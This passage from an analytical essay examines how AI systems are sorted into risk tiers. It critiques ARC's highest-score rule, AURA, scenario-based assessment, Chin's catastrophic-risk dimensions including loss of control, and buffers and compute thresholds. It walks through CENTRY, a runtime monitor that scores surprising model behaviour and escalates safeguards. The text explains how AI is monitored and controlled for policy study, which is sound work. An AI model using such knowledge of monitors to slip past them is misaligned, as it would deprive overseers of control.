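In practice, an agent's ARC tier is its highest score. Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps to separate Medium from Low, but under their rules it never changes the result. An average of at least 1.5 requires a score of 2 or 3 on some dimension, which already rules out Low. The clause about borderline cases has no obvious use either, because an agent either has a score above 1 or doesn't. The L5 condition matters only if an assessor chooses L5 but scores the agent below 3 for autonomy, which would be inconsistent.

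Setting a system's tier by its highest score makes sense if each high-scoring property is enough to cause serious harm by itself. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. But some harms occur only when several conditions are present together. Under the highest-score rule, an agent that reads medical records, shows them only to the patient's doctor and can't act on them gets the same tier as an unsupervised robot, because it scores 3 for data sensitivity.

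The rule also magnifies mistakes. If an assessor wrongly gives a 3 in 3% of judgements, 31% of agents that belong in a lower tier will end up in High, because each agent gets twelve scores. OpenAI's requirement that a model pass all three cybersecurity tests is biased the other way, towards lower tiers.

One of the scores in the table shows that a single judgement can change an agent's tier. The typical transaction agent executes payments, and the scoring guide gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet Liu and colleagues score it 1 for action authority, the level for systems that only read or advise. A 3 would have moved it from Medium to High. They acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Their examples are typical cases rather than assessments of real systems, so they have not yet shown how often assessors using ARC agree.

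*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) offers a compromise between the average and the highest score. It calculates a weighted average from 0 to 100, with sample cut-offs at 30 and 60, and separately measures how concentrated the risk is. If ARC's scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1 and all the dimensions have equal weight, the refund agent's average is 17, which is Low, so the sample rule would approve its actions automatically. But the concentration measure, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores, is 62 out of 100. For a low average with high concentration, *AURA* recommends a targeted review of the outliers, here the agent's power to pay refunds. The shop could then focus on checking payments instead of applying every High control. Someone still has to set the cut-off for high concentration.

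### Scenarios, kinds of risk and running estimates

ARC scores an agent, but the same agent can be much more dangerous in one place than another. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep the EU AI Act's four risk categories but apply them to scenarios instead of fields of use. They worked from the May 2023 draft of the law and borrowed their method from research on climate change. The risk in a scenario depends on four factors:

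- the hazard, such as biased data or an opaque model
- exposure, meaning the people, property and rights within reach of the hazard
- vulnerability, meaning whatever makes those people more likely to suffer, such as poverty or illness
- the response, meaning the safeguards and laws that already reduce the harm

The factors can also make one another worse. For example, unrepresentative data does more damage in a model that has also learned its training examples too closely.

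A café might use the recruitment chatbot from the discussion of the AI Act to choose between ten applicants for a weekend job, with the owner reading every application. The largest employer in a small town might use it to reject thousands of people, including some with speech disabilities that the chatbot handles badly. Both uses are high-risk under the Act, but they could fall into different categories under Novelli and colleagues' scheme.

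The scenario method makes a product's classification harder to predict. A provider can look up "recruitment" in a list before it writes any code, but it may not yet know who will buy the product or which safeguards the buyer will have. In Kaplow's terms, the method moves the law from a rule towards a standard. Novelli and colleagues illustrate the four factors with general examples and do not rate actual products, so it is unclear whether two assessors would construct the same scenario.

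In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes six risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, on seven dimensions. They are whether the harm is intended, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, who causes it, how many agents are involved, whether the path to harm is linear, whether the harm affects outsiders, and whether it is a direct or secondary effect. Chin cites psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent for combining dimensions with categories.

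Most of these are not dimensions in the sense used here, because they offer two options instead of a scale. ICD-11's trait descriptions have a similar limitation. The options can still help people choose safeguards. Intentional misuse, for example, calls for checking customers' identities, while a failure that spreads through many connected systems calls for studying the whole network.

The two-way choices lose a lot of detail, however. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks get the same entry on six of the seven dimensions and differ only in whether the actor must be human. Chin also classes the harm from such weapons as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those directly involved, although the victims of a released virus would mostly be bystanders. Estimating the share of harm that falls on outsiders would have made this problem easier to notice. The account is qualitative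 and gives no probabilities, and its evidence comes from comparisons with historical events, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, rather than from tests of AI systems.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes the most thoroughly continuous of these proposals, a monitoring program that would watch an AI system at work and keep updating three risk ratings from 0 to 1, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. At each step, the program would predict what the system will do, measure how surprising the actual behaviour is, infer which component is the likely cause and decide whether to intervene.

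In their worked example, a clinician asks a medical assistant about taking two drugs together. The assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed, and cites no source. CENTRY had given such a confident, unsupported answer a probability of only 4%. Its surprise score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

surprise = −ln(0.04) = 3.22

This is above the alarm level of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. CENTRY then estimates a hidden score for data risk, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this score is above zero, which is 0.977. The ratings for hardware and the model are only 0.011 and 0.036, so the program identifies the data as the cause.

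CENTRY then uses cut-offs to choose its response. If the data rating is 0.3 or less, it makes no changes to the assistant. Between 0.3 and 0.9, it disables the assistant's least reliable source. Above 0.9, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer, so a rating of 0.977 triggers the strictest response. Even here, a continuous measurement leads to one of a few fixed responses, but each step adds only one safeguard, so a rating of 0.91 has only slightly different consequences from one of 0.89.

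Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration, and the example is not a trial on a real medical assistant. They explain how researchers could test CENTRY, for instance by deliberately degrading a system's data and checking that the data rating rises while the other two stay about the same. The mathematical guarantees depend on conditions that someone would have to establish for each system, such as well-calibrated risk estimates.

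### Softening a sharp boundary

Spreading duties over several steps reduces the reward for staying below any one of them. In the earlier compute example, a single $5 million jump gave developers a reason to cut their training by up to 15.8%. If lawmakers split it into four jumps of $1.25 million at well-separated points, developers would have reason to cut by no more than 7.9% at each. If planned model sizes are spread evenly, about twice as many developers would shrink their models, but each would lose a quarter as much on average, so the total waste would halve. Each of these developers would also escape only a quarter of the duties.

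British safety regulation has a more gradual version, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Novelli and colleagues describe it, the principle divides risks into intolerable, tolerable and broadly accepted. In the tolerable range, an operator must keep reducing the risk until more effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator just above the lower limit has little to do, because few further measures would be justified. The duty grows as the risk rises, and only risks above the upper limit are ruled out entirely.

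An AI regulator could do the same with testing. It might require 100 hours of outside testing at a capability score of 1 and another 100 hours for each additional point, and ban release only at the top of the scale. A rise of 0.1 points would then add 10 hours of testing. Lawmakers should also ensure that a higher risk never leads to a weaker duty. Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY's responses have this property if its designers put the thresholds in the right order.

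A buffer deals with a different problem, which is that a dangerous model may happen to score below the line. Google DeepMind's earlier level can work as a buffer, provided the duties attached to it are light. A buffer may also have to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 2, and a company acts at 1.5 to allow for test error. If models gain 0.4 points between tests, the company has to act at 1.1 instead, so that a model doesn't become dangerous before its next test.

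Banerjee and Raju build a buffer into one of their guarantees by requiring the predicted rating plus the largest possible error to stay within the limit. If the limit were 0.3 and the largest possible error 0.05, CENTRY would have to keep the predicted rating at 0.25 or below.

Companies should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If a company has already lowered a cost-based cut-off to allow for test error, it should add a further buffer only for something else, such as progress between tests.

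Even a well-placed cut-off becomes outdated. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk because the technology changes so quickly, and Paz argues that governments should treat policies as hypotheses to test and revise. Both the cut-off and the class assigned to a particular system need revising. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent when it gains new integrations, moves to a different kind of deployment or gets access to more data. In the invented shop, raising the refund limit from £50 to £5,000 should also prompt a new assessment.

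It is safer to revise the cut-off on a fixed schedule than on demand. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it had to meet it, and even a well-founded change looks suspicious then. If lawmakers set the review dates years ahead, nobody can know which company's model will be close to the cut-off on those dates.

The dates have to be close together because, if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability will be about 2.4 times too high after six months. Lawmakers could instead write a law in which the threshold halves every 4.6 months. It would be as predictable as a constant threshold, because developers could look up the figure for any future date. But if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the threshold would be four times too low after two years, so the rate of decline would need its own reviews.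 Developers might also rush models out before the threshold drops, but they would gain much less by doing so if it fell by about 14% every month instead of by five-sixths once a year.
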